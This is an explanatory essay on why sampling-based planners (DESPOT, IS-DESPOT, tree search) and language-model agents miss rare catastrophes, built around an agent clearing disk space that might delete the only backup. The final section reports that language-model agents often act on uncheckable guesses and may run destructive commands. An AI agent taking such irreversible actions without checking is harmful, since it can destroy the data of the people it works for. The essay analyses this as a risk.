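For the backup, p is 0.001, so the chance of missing it falls from 61% in 500 simulations to 37% in 1,000 and 5% in 3,000. A planner needs about 3/p simulations for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

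Simulating the backup's destruction once does not give the planner an accurate value for the broad delete command. The true value is −40.01, but the planner estimates about −90 if one simulation in 500 destroys the backup, and about −190 if two do. These estimates are right on average, but the planner has to act on a single estimate. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) points out that the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of simulations. In this example, reducing the typical error to 5 units would take about 100,000 simulations.

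Some disasters happen only when two rare conditions hold at once. Suppose 1 directory in 100 holds a backup, and in 1 of every 1,000 such cases all the other copies have failed. The probability of both is 1 in 100,000, so a planner would need 100,000 simulations on average to see the combination once. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), a paper on finding failures in safety-critical systems, shows that even a perfect model of the second condition does not help unless the search already concentrates on cases where the first one holds.

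### Planning from a few hundred scenarios

DESPOT, which Ye and colleagues designed for real-time planning, samples a small number K of *scenarios* and searches for the policy with the best average result across them. Each scenario consists of a starting state drawn from the current belief and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so any sequence of actions has exactly one result within a scenario.

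With 500 scenarios, the ten trillion branches in the earlier ten-step example shrink to at most about 5 billion, and DESPOT builds only the most promising of these. Ye and colleagues found that 500 scenarios can work well even for some very large problems.

DESPOT tests every action against the same scenarios. If none of those scenarios contains the disaster, the planner leaves it out of every action's value, and comparing the actions will not reveal the omission.

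A policy may also do well in the sampled scenarios by luck. DESPOT therefore subtracts a penalty for each decision point in a policy, which discourages elaborate plans that fit the sample too closely. The penalty offers little protection against a disaster missing from the sample, because a reckless plan can be very simple, like the broad command, which is a single action.

### Simulating the important futures

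Luo, Bai and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, present a version called IS-DESPOT. It uses *importance sampling*, which draws futures from a chosen distribution q instead of their natural probabilities p. If the sampled futures are s₁ to s_K and f(s_i) is the value of each, the estimate is

(1/K) × Σ f(s_i) × p(s_i) / q(s_i).

A planner that simulates some future 60 times as often as it would naturally occur gives each instance one sixtieth of the weight. Its estimate of the value is still right on average, as long as it has some chance of simulating every future that affects that value.

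Random error is lowest when q(s) is proportional to |f(s)| × p(s), the size of a future's gain or loss times its probability. For the broad command, the harmless case scores 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 and the lost backup scores 0.001 × 50,000 = 50, so the planner should simulate the lost backup about 83% of the time. It would then need about 1/1,250 as many simulations as ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy.

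To use this ideal distribution, the planner would already have to know the values it is trying to estimate. Luo and colleagues approximate it by running DESPOT 50,000 times in advance and recording how much reward follows each state. They group similar states by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and give each state the score

b(s) × √(mean² + variance).

Here b(s) is the probability of state s under the current belief, and the mean and variance are calculated from the rewards that followed similar states. The variance matters because a dangerous state may usually lead to a good outcome and only occasionally to a terrible one.

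Simulating one danger more often leaves fewer simulations for other futures. If q makes a fairly common event very rare, the few simulations that include it get enormous weights and the estimate becomes erratic. Luo and colleagues' guarantee for IS-DESPOT therefore allows an error proportional to both the largest such weight and R_max/K, where R_max is again the largest reward or loss. With a possible loss of 10,000 and 500 scenarios, R_max/K is already 20, and the other factors increase the allowed error. Like the bound on pruning hypotheses, this guarantee is weak when the possible loss is large and the planner has few scenarios.

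### A tiger behind one of two doors

In a standard test problem called Tiger, an agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the door without a tiger behind it. Before choosing, it can listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. Luo and colleagues made a version called AsymmetricTiger, in which the tiger is behind the right door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when the tiger is there carries a penalty of 10,000.

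Opening the right door immediately is worth 0.99×10 − 0.01×10,000 = −90.1. If the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left, the chance that it is really on the right falls to

(0.01×0.15) / (0.01×0.15 + 0.99×0.85) ≈ 0.0018.

The table continues this calculation. It is an illustration based on the rules of the task, not a result from the experiment.

| Times the agent has heard the tiger on the left | Chance the tiger is on the right | True value of opening the right door | Chance that 500 natural samples contain no tiger on the right |
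|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −90.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.18% | −7.8 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.03% | +6.9 | 85% |

After one reassuring listen, the agent should not open the right-hand door. But 41% of the time, none of its 500 samples has the tiger behind that door, so it values opening the door at +10 and opens it. After two such listens, opening the door is worth about +6.9, but about 15% of the time at least one sample has the tiger there, and the agent underestimates the value as −10 or less.

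In the experiment, rewards from states with the tiger on the right averaged about −66, with a variance of about 567,000. Using the scoring formula, IS-DESPOT put the tiger there in 60% of its starting states instead of 1%. A formula that used only the mean would have given 13%. IS-DESPOT was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, but DESPOT did not reach that level even with 500.

### Where importance sampling helps

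Luo and colleagues compared the planners on five tasks, with one second of planning time per step. They also tried a *normalized* version of IS-DESPOT, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by K. This adds a small bias but often reduces random error. The table gives the average total reward, with later rewards discounted.

| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | Normalized IS-DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
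| AsymmetricTiger | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Collision avoidance | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

In the collision task, an aircraft receives a penalty of 1,000 if it hits a randomly moving obstacle. Only the normalized version shows a clear improvement, because the other difference is within the margin of error. In the demining task, a robot searches a field for mines and receives a penalty of 1,000 if it steps on one. Importance sampling helped in this task by reducing the number of explosions.

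Importance sampling made little difference in RockSample, where a robot looks for valuable rocks and there is no rare disaster. It would not help in the original Tiger problem either. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and the penalty for finding it is the same, so the natural probabilities are already the best ones to sample from.

Pocman is a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the player cannot always see the ghosts. Luo and colleagues first tried a distribution they designed themselves, which raised the probability of a ghost chasing the player by the same amount at every distance. It scored 317.02, no better than DESPOT. The learned distribution, which varied the increase with distance, scored 326.92. So knowing what the danger is may not be enough to choose a good q.

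Luo and colleagues also tested IS-DESPOT on a small self-driving vehicle. They used near-collisions under DESPOT to identify three kinds of event that the planner had failed to sample: pedestrians who suddenly change direction, brakes that fail several times in a row, and distracted people who walk into the vehicle. They then manually raised the probability of sampling these events. In 15,000 simulated trials per planner, IS-DESPOT had about a quarter as many collisions as DESPOT, with similar travel times.

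Raising the penalty for a collision did little to reduce the collision rate, as expected if the planner was overlooking the risk rather than accepting it.

*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) replaces the hand-made distribution with a neural network. The network chooses which routes of other road users to simulate more often, and learns to make the planner's estimated value as low as possible. The planner then looks for the best response. In 400 simulated test drives, this system had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 time steps, compared with 0.014 and 0.016 for two versions of DESPOT with simpler rules for choosing what to simulate.

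### Catastrophes in a tree search

Monte Carlo tree search has a further difficulty, because earlier results determine which actions it simulates next. Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, examine the common rule UCB1, which chooses the action i with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(ln n / n_i).

Here n is the total number of simulations and n_i is the number that used action i. The second term favors actions that the planner has tried less often, and the constant c sets how strongly.

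Kim and colleagues tested the rule on a *bandit* problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown rewards. One option usually gave a reward of about −30 and the other about −70, but each had a 10% chance of giving −1,000 instead. The first was better, averaging −127 against the second's −163. With c set to 50, a value that worked well without catastrophes, UCB1 chose the better option only 60% of the time.

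For example, suppose the first trial of the better option returns −1,000. After 10,000 trials of the other option, the better one gets a bonus of 50 × √(ln 10,000), or about 152. Its score is then −848, against about −163 for the other, so the rule still does not try it again. With c at 400 instead of 50, the rule would try it again within about 200 trials. But a large constant wastes simulations on poor actions in parts of the tree where nothing terrible can happen.

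Kim and colleagues propose three remedies. *Adaptive UCB* has two values of c, one suited to catastrophes and one to ordinary rewards, and learns which gives better results at each point in the tree. The second modifies *Thompson sampling*, in which the planner draws a plausible value for each action from its current beliefs and picks the action with the highest draw. The modified version keeps separate estimates for ordinary rewards, for catastrophic ones and for how often each occurs, so one catastrophe changes the estimated frequency of catastrophes without distorting the estimate of an ordinary result. In the experiments, Kim and colleagues gave the planner the approximate size of the catastrophic loss in advance.

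They tested these two remedies on a planner that reroutes an unmanned aircraft after it loses its GPS signal, with a penalty of 10,000 for coming too close to another aircraft. Compared with the average of all the methods tested, adaptive UCB scored 24% better and the modified Thompson sampling 28% better. UCB1 scored 17% better with the larger of two fixed constants and 72% worse with the smaller.

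The third remedy, *splitting*, makes copies of simulations that come close to a disaster. The designer defines levels of closeness, and whenever a simulation reaches a new level, the planner continues several copies from that point and averages their results. Suppose a disaster has three stages, each with a 1-in-10 chance of following from the one before. Without splitting, an average of 0.5 out of 500 simulations reach the disaster. If the planner makes ten copies after each of the first two stages, an average of 50 copies reach it, and each counts as one hundredth of a simulation.

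In the aircraft experiment, Kim and colleagues set the levels at 500 and 200 feet from another aircraft and made two copies at each. Splitting improved the result of adaptive UCB by 16% and that of the modified Thompson sampling by 12%, with less than 10% more computing time. They note that the results depend heavily on the choice of levels and the number of copies.

Splitting works well for disasters that develop in stages, such as collisions. It would not help with the broad delete command, which goes from harmless to catastrophic in one step. The backup is either in the directory at the start or not, so the planner has to sample more starting states in which it is there.

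### Planning for the worst part of a sample

Several recent planners score actions by conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, instead of the overall average. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes tree searches that store a distribution of results for each action. One version saves memory by merging the two results that are closest in value, so a single extreme loss would tend to stay separate. On benchmarks that offer a choice between safe and risky options, these searches produced fewer catastrophic outcomes. Trinh and colleagues attribute the improvement to "preserved tail information, not better exploration". The stored distribution still omits any disaster that no simulation reaches.

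A planner that concentrates on the worst outcomes also needs more simulations. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) proves a safety guarantee in which the required number of visits grows with the inverse square of the fraction of outcomes considered. Moving from the worst 10% to the worst 1% therefore takes 100 times as many visits.

Zhang and colleagues allow for small samples by adding a margin to the estimated risk. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. In a simulated highway task, the average loss in the worst 10% of cases fell from about 0.70 with ordinary tree search to 0.24, and the average reward doubled. But the margin shrinks even if every visit was harmless. Its size also depends on the range of possible losses, so designers who underestimate that range will make the margin too small.

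*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR at each step of planning from a belief. Its planners reduced this risk measure by 17% to 51% in two tasks, compared with planners that maximize average reward. The evaluation considered the worst 10% of outcomes but sampled only five possible next beliefs at each branching point. About 95% of the time, five samples will miss an outcome that has a 1% chance of occurring, so these results provide little evidence about much rarer disasters.

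A planner can instead keep track of how much probability its simulations have left out. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) derives bounds on the full problem from a tree that contains only some of the states and observations. In the disk-space example, suppose every simulation places the backup elsewhere. If the planner has the exact probability of this case, 0.999, it can assume a loss of 50,000 for the remaining 0.001. It can then calculate, without simulating the loss, that the broad command could be worth as little as −40.01. This method needs the exact probability of the simulated cases, which many simulators do not provide, and a realistic figure for the worst loss.

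### Disasters that sampling cannot find

If a planner learns what to sample from earlier simulations, those simulations can also miss rare outcomes. If a disaster occurs in 1 run out of 100,000, there is a 61% chance that 50,000 training runs never include it. Luo and colleagues also needed a realistic simulator, and they chose the features for grouping states by hand. If they had left out the distance to the nearest mine, for example, the planner could not have learned to focus its sampling on states where the robot was close to one.

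The model may also give the disaster too low a probability. IS-DESPOT reweights its samples to match the model's probabilities, so it would not correct that error. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) presents a sampling planner that allows for errors in the model's predictions of each action's effects. In two test problems where those predictions were wrong, it had far fewer catastrophic failures than a standard sampling planner.

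If the model gives a disaster zero probability, its weight p/q is zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate however often the planner simulates it. The planner never simulates a disaster that the model cannot represent. For example, the driving model that Danesh and colleagues use leaves out road users hidden from view, so no choice of q would make the planner simulate a cyclist behind a parked truck.

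## Outcomes that were never on the list

A planner cannot prune, sample or reweight an outcome it has never considered. Theories of limited awareness explain how it might revise its beliefs after discovering such an outcome, and how it might allow for surprises beforehand. These theories are more useful for estimating how likely a surprise is than how bad it could be. In experiments, people underestimate the probability of causes missing from a list. In financial markets, many investors can overlook the same risk at once.

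### Missing is different from impossible

An agent with no entry for a lost backup has no probability to compare with a pruning threshold or to adjust through importance sampling.

Leaving the backup off the list is also different from giving it a probability of zero. An agent that thinks a backup is impossible would bet that the directory doesn't contain one. An agent that has never thought of backups has no view on that bet or the opposite one. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, notes that the economist Burkhard Schipper uses this difference to detect unawareness from people's choices.

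In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect, and someone who momentarily forgets about health when choosing a career is unaware of that consideration. The definition is broad enough to cover the backup example, because an agent can know what a backup is and still not think of one while clearing a directory.

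Dietrich distinguishes lists that are too coarse from lists that are incomplete. In his example, a planner is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island. The list is too coarse if it treats a tsunami as a single possibility, whatever direction it might come from, and incomplete if the planner doesn't foresee a tsunami at all. Like any merged outcome, a coarse entry can still lead to the right choice if its average value is right, but an unforeseen tsunami has no entry whose value could be corrected.

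### When an omission does no harm

Grant and Quiggin give two conditions under which a planner can safely leave things out. The first concerns utility. Let u be the value of the part of the outcome that the planner considers, and w the value of the part it omits. The total value must have the form

u + w + k × u × w,

where k is a constant and both 1 + ku and 1 + kw are always positive. The second condition is that the facts the planner considers are statistically independent of those it omits.

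To see why this works, compare two options, A and B, while holding the omitted part fixed. The difference in their total value is

(u_A − u_B) × (1 + kw).

The last factor is always positive, so the omitted facts can widen or narrow the gap between the options but never reverse it. Independence ensures that the wide gaps don't coincide with particular states on the planner's list. If k is zero, the gap never changes and the planner doesn't need independence.

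The two delete commands fail the first condition because which one is better depends on where the backup is. No value of k allows the ranking to reverse in this way. Grant and Quiggin call their conditions "quite stringent". Like Savage's test for a microcosm, the conditions are hard to check without knowing what the planner has left out.

### Adding a newly discovered disaster

When a planner discovers a new outcome, it must assign it a probability. Karni and Vierø propose a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010). In their model, a state specifies which outcome each option would produce, so two options and two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine. Discovering a third option instead raises it to eight, because each of the original four states splits in two.

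People can also discover that an action may cause an outcome they already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the disease but did not imagine that their precaution could spread it.

For all three kinds of discovery, Karni and Vierø derive a rule they call *reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B were both on the old list with positive probabilities, then

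P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B).

When a discovery splits an old state, the rule applies to the total probability of its parts. The name comes from reversing ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a person rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Under this rule, a person adds a possibility and scales the others down.

Suppose the agent with the full disk has listed only two possibilities: the directory holds old logs, or it holds old logs and a colleague's unfinished work. It then realizes that the only backup might be there, and uses company records to estimate the probability at 0.001. The rule multiplies each of the original probabilities by 0.999.

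| Contents of the directory | Utility of the broad command | Probability before the discovery | Probability after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only old logs | +12.2 | 0.9 | 0.8991 |
| Old logs and unfinished work | −10 | 0.1 | 0.0999 |
| The only backup | −50,000 | Not listed | 0.001 |
| **Expected utility of the broad command** | | **9.98** | **−40.03** |

Logs alone are still nine times as likely as logs with unfinished work. Careful deletion is always worth +8, so the discovery reverses the planner's choice.

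Reverse Bayesianism fixes only the ratios among old possibilities, so it did not supply the 0.001. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a starting probability either. That is a fair comparison, but the choice here depends on that probability, since a low enough chance of a backup would still favor the broad command.

Dietrich derives the same rule for probabilities and a similar one for utilities. After a discovery, utilities may change scale, but the gaps between old outcomes must keep their relative sizes. In a later version by Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can also rule out states that the decision-maker previously thought possible.

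### Discoveries that change the old ratios

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that rational people can break the rule. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Somebody then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities has changed.

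The same thing can happen when a discovery only splits the old possibilities. A person wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. They think easy language is more likely because the cinema's owner is simple-minded. They associate easy language with thrillers, so they become more confident that the film is a thriller.

Defenders of the rule could answer that "they are having an affair" means something different once the party is a possibility, so the ratio is no longer between the same two claims. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc. Mahtani (2020) adds in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that if every discovery created new propositions, the rule would have no content.

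Another defense is that the person first adds the new possibility without changing the old ratios, then revises the ratios by ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. A defender might also say that the filmgoer is only correcting earlier sloppy reasoning, since the owner's simple-mindedness was already known. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the filmgoer could not have made the connection without the idea of language difficulty.

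They also consider a weaker rule, which preserves the old probabilities conditional on the truth being on the old list. This rule allows for the surprise party but not for the film, because the old list of films already covered every case. They conclude that no general rule determines which beliefs should stay fixed.

Mahtani's examples make a purely formal rule look even less likely. Suppose you hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. If you realize that there may be another tenant, it seems reasonable to become less confident that the singer is the landlord. Now suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should keep its probability of one half, and the two designs should share the other half.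 Both discoveries add a second way for one of two equally likely possibilities to come true, but the probabilities should change in different ways. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies that a theory must settle how the list of possibilities changes before it settles how to assign probabilities to them.

In practice, an agent that discovers a possibility often gets evidence about it too. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, point out that telling someone about a possibility can give them information about it as well as make them aware of it. If a colleague asks the agent whether it has checked for backups, the question suggests that a backup may exist. The speaker may also have a motive for raising the possibility, which *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses for strategic settings.

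These objections seem right, but they matter little in the backup example. Even if the discovery made old logs 99 times as likely as unfinished work, instead of nine times, the broad command would still be worth about −38, because the probability and severity of the new disaster matter far more than the ratio between the original outcomes.

### An entry for "something else"

A planner can prepare for the discovery of new outcomes by adding a *catch-all* entry to its list, such as "something else" or "none of the above". In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) describe a patient choosing between an established medication and a new one. The patient might bet that the new drug is more likely to work but still take the old one, for fear of side effects nobody has identified yet. We could not explain both choices if the list contained only "success" and "failure".

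Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can form a clear idea of every other way the world might be. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, they instead recommend a catch-all that covers only what the decision-maker suspects is missing from the list. They apply it to solar radiation management, a proposed technique for counteracting climate change. A policymaker might prefer to use the technique in every listed scenario but still reject it, because unlisted scenarios could be bad enough to outweigh the benefits.

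A planner can use past surprises to estimate a probability for the catch-all. Suppose it has records of 1,000 broad deletions, three of which had results that were not on its list. It might then give "something else" a probability of 0.003. This probability does not necessarily fall as the planner learns more. Karni and Vierø observe that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

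The utility of a surprise is harder to estimate than its probability. If careful deletion is always worth +8 and the listed outcomes of the broad command average 9.98, the broad command is better only if the average surprise is worth more than about −650. Suppose one surprise in three is a lost backup and the others are worth −20 each. The average surprise is then worth about −16,700. But there is a 30% chance that none of the three surprises in the records was a lost backup, in which case the agent would estimate −20 and run the broad command. It would then be underestimating the average loss by a factor of more than 800, even if it had the probability of a surprise exactly right.

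Decision theorists often infer utilities from the bets a person would accept, but nobody can promise to deliver "something else" if everything that happens is on the list. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets to deliver the unknown outcome only in states where a surprise occurs. They interpret the resulting utility as the decision-maker's fear of the unknown or excitement about it. Steele and Stefánsson think this utility should rest on evidence, as other utilities do, such as how badly surprises from earlier technologies turned out. Their approach is better suited to a planner that has to protect other people's files, because an agent's excitement about surprises isn't evidence about what it might destroy.

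In a later model, which Karni and Vierø describe, Simon Grant and John Quiggin avoid estimating this utility by treating every unfavorable surprise as worse than anything on the list. Any option that could lead to such a surprise then ranks below every option that could not. This rule is too crude for most planners, because even careful deletion can lead to an unfavorable surprise.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a consistency requirement. If a planner expects that it would prefer careful deletion once it knew what it had overlooked, it should prefer careful deletion now. A planner can apply this requirement without describing the missing outcome, but it needs some reason to expect that its preference would change.

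### Distrusting every entry

Modica does not give his decision-maker a separate entry for surprises. The agent suspects instead that every listed outcome hides some variation. An option that seems certain to produce a good outcome is therefore worth less to the agent than actually having that outcome, and an option that seems certain to produce a bad one is not quite as bad as the outcome itself. Somewhere in between is a neutral outcome, for which the two are equal. If x is the value of the listed outcome and n is the neutral value, the option is worth

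n + α × (x − n),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the agent's trust in its model. It may differ from one outcome to another.

If n is 0 and α is 0.7, an option that seems certain to yield +10 is worth only +7, so the agent would rather keep something it already has that is worth +8. This is a sensible reason to leave a directory alone when clearing it would bring little benefit.

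But Modica also assumes that the agent ranks seemingly certain options in the same order as their listed outcomes. If the list gives +10 for the broad command and +8 for careful deletion, the agent prefers the broad command, however little it trusts the list. To choose correctly, it would need to suspect that the broad command in particular could have a much worse result.

### How people judge incomplete lists

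People also tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other groups saw versions without three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how often each branch they saw would be the cause.

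People who noticed the gaps should have moved the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems". The last column shows the probability that entry should have received, based on the answers of the group with the full diagram.

| Version of the diagram | Average share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Without starter, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
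| Without battery, fuel and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The participants knew that cars have batteries, but they assigned most of the omitted branches' probability to the branches they could see. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain such results in *Support Theory*. They propose that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that each description has a level of support, s, based on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

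s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

*Unpacking* a description into specific cases can raise the probability people assign to it by reminding them of cases they had overlooked. In one experiment, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to a given cause. They gave "natural causes" an average of 58%. Students who judged the components separately gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%.

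Doctors show the same tendency. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a patient with abdominal pain to two groups of physicians. The first group judged the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group also saw three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. They gave these three and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69%.

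The effect has limits. *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (Hirt and Castellan, 1988) argued that people may reassign a missing cause to a related branch, so somebody who counts an ignition fault as a battery problem has not necessarily forgotten it. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing unusual examples of a category can lower its judged probability, perhaps because people focus on the weak examples and neglect the common ones.

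Unpacking a category into specific outcomes can raise its estimated probability without making the estimate more accurate. In Tversky and Koehler's experiment, unpacking raised the estimate for unnatural causes of death from 32% to 53%, although the true figure was below 10%. Unpacking can remind a planner of a missing disaster, but the planner still needs evidence to estimate how likely that disaster is.

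### When investors overlook the same risk

*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models a market in which investors want safe investments but overlook certain unlikely risks. Banks meet the demand by creating securities that seem safe but are exposed to those risks, which the banks may overlook too.

Suppose a pool of loans will pay $100 in good times, $90 in a downturn and $40 in a crisis. An investor who considers all three cases would treat only $40 as safe. If investors leave out the crisis, a bank can sell them $90 of claims as safe investments, more than twice what the loans would pay in a crisis.

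Bad news may later bring the crisis to investors' attention. They then try to exchange the new securities for traditional safe ones, such as government bonds, and the price of the new securities falls. In the model, this can happen even if nobody has borrowed money to invest, because too many of the new securities were issued.

If only one investor had overlooked the crisis, they could sell to others who had already allowed for it. When most investors have overlooked it, they all want to sell at once, and few buyers will take the risk at the old price.

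## How language-model agents choose which outcomes to consider

A language-model agent seldom starts with a list of possible outcomes. It builds one as it works and often never writes it down. The agent can omit a disaster from this list at several points, for example when it predicts what a command will do or discards a plan that seems slow. In recent experiments, agents often acted on guesses they could have checked, and their plans turned out worse than they had predicted. After a real accident, it can be impossible to tell whether the agent overlooked the danger or accepted it.

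### From the task to the command

Suppose the agent with the full disk plans by *tree search*, in which a language model proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them. The table tracks the backup through one search.

| Stage | What the agent does | How the lost backup can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the task | Takes in the request, a summary of the disk and some file names | Omission, if nothing it reads makes it think of a backup; merging, if the summary calls everything "old files" |
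| Proposing actions | Writes a few commands to compare | Omission of an option, such as opening the directory first |
| Predicting results | Describes what each command would do | Pruning, if it keeps only the likeliest result; a sampling gap, if it draws a few results at random |
| Scoring | Gives each predicted result a number | Merging, if "disk space freed" gets the value of a harmless deletion |
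| Discarding branches | Keeps the plans with the best scores | Pruning of a slower plan that would have revealed the backup |
| Acting | Runs the first command of the best plan | No new loss, but the agent can no longer correct an earlier one |

Many agents use a simpler format called ReAct, in which the model writes some brief reasoning, issues one command, reads the result and repeats. The middle stages may then take one sentence or not happen.

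Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, describe a planner that carries out most of the stages separately. With typical settings, the model proposes four actions, predicts one result for each, and continues from each result until it is three steps deep. That makes up to 84 predicted steps. The planner values each action as

Q = r − λ + γ × V.

Here r is the predicted immediate reward, λ is a small penalty for every step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the model's estimate of how good the resulting situation is. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. The penalty λ favors short plans, so it counts against any plan that begins by looking in the directory.

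The planner runs the model at a *temperature* of zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. If the model predicts "disk space freed" for the broad delete command once, it will predict the same thing 500 times. Random simulations would eventually include a case where the directory holds a backup, but repeating this prediction won't, even if the model would answer "about 1 in 1,000" when asked how likely that case is.

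Holt and colleagues improve the model's predictions by having it write down short facts after each attempt at a task. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the agent falls into a hole, records where the hole is and avoids it next time. On a small board, the facts contributed more to the agent's reward than the tree search did. The full planner, which used both, had a total reward of about 32. An agent with the facts but no tree search had 20, a difference within the margin of error, while an agent with a tree search but no facts had −56.

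The agent keeps a new fact only if that fact would have improved the model's predictions of the attempt that just ended. This filter removes invented facts, but it would probably also remove a true warning about a danger that did not occur. For example, "This directory may hold the only backup" does not improve the prediction of a cleanup in which nothing went wrong, so the agent may have to lose a backup before it can record the risk.

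Tree of Thoughts, an older method, searches over partly written plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) evaluates a version that runs for six rounds. In each round, the model writes three continuations of each of two unfinished plans, scores all six from 0 to 10 and keeps the best two. The small world here is implicit, because the possibilities the model considered appear only as a score. With three of the four models, Tree of Thoughts solved fewer problems than a direct request for a plan, and it used about 22 times as much text.

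### A list of outcomes in writing

DeLLMa makes the small world explicit. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, designed it to take a language model through the steps of expected utility theory:

1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the user's goal, and a few plausible values for each. With five factors and four values each, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, states.
2. It rates each value in words, on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the words into probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
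3. The program draws a sample of states and combines each with every available action. The model ranks these combinations in small batches, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
4. The program averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

A user can read the list and see that "location of the backup" is missing, which is an advantage over a score from 0 to 10. But each step can still mishandle a rare disaster that is on the list.

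The scale in step 2 can't distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, since both are "very unlikely". If the program converts "very unlikely" to 0.05, the agent treats the 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the backup as 50 times larger than it is. It is right to delete carefully, but it would be just as cautious about a danger a thousand times less likely. More accurate probabilities would bring back the sampling gap, because even 64 sampled states per action, the most Liu and colleagues used, would miss a 1-in-1,000 event 94% of the time.

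Assuming that two events are independent can hide disasters that happen only when both occur. If a directory holds a backup 1% of the time and the other copies are bad 1% of the time, the program calculates the chance of both as 1 in 10,000. If one tends to cause the other, the true chance could be close to 1 in 100.

The rankings in step 3 cause a different problem. A destroyed backup ranks last in every comparison, whether its utility is −1,000 or −50,000. That difference reverses the choice between the two delete commands, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between them.

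Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 problems about which fruit to plant and 120 about which stock to buy. At its best setting, DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose the best fruit 73.3% of the time, against 33.3% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model that was given the problem directly. Both models are now long out of date, but the effects of changing the list of factors are a more lasting result. In a version with fewer samples, removing one factor at random lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the fruit problems from 60.0% to 55.0%, while replacing all the probabilities with equal ones lowered it only to 58.3%.

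Those small losses are not reassuring about rare disasters, because the experiment counted a choice as correct if that fruit or stock earned the most in the following period. A choice with a 1% chance of ruin would usually count as correct, because the ruin would not happen in most periods. Before planning, the models also condensed an 8,721-word market report to about 700 words, which could easily remove a danger that the report mentions only once.

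### Filling gaps with guesses

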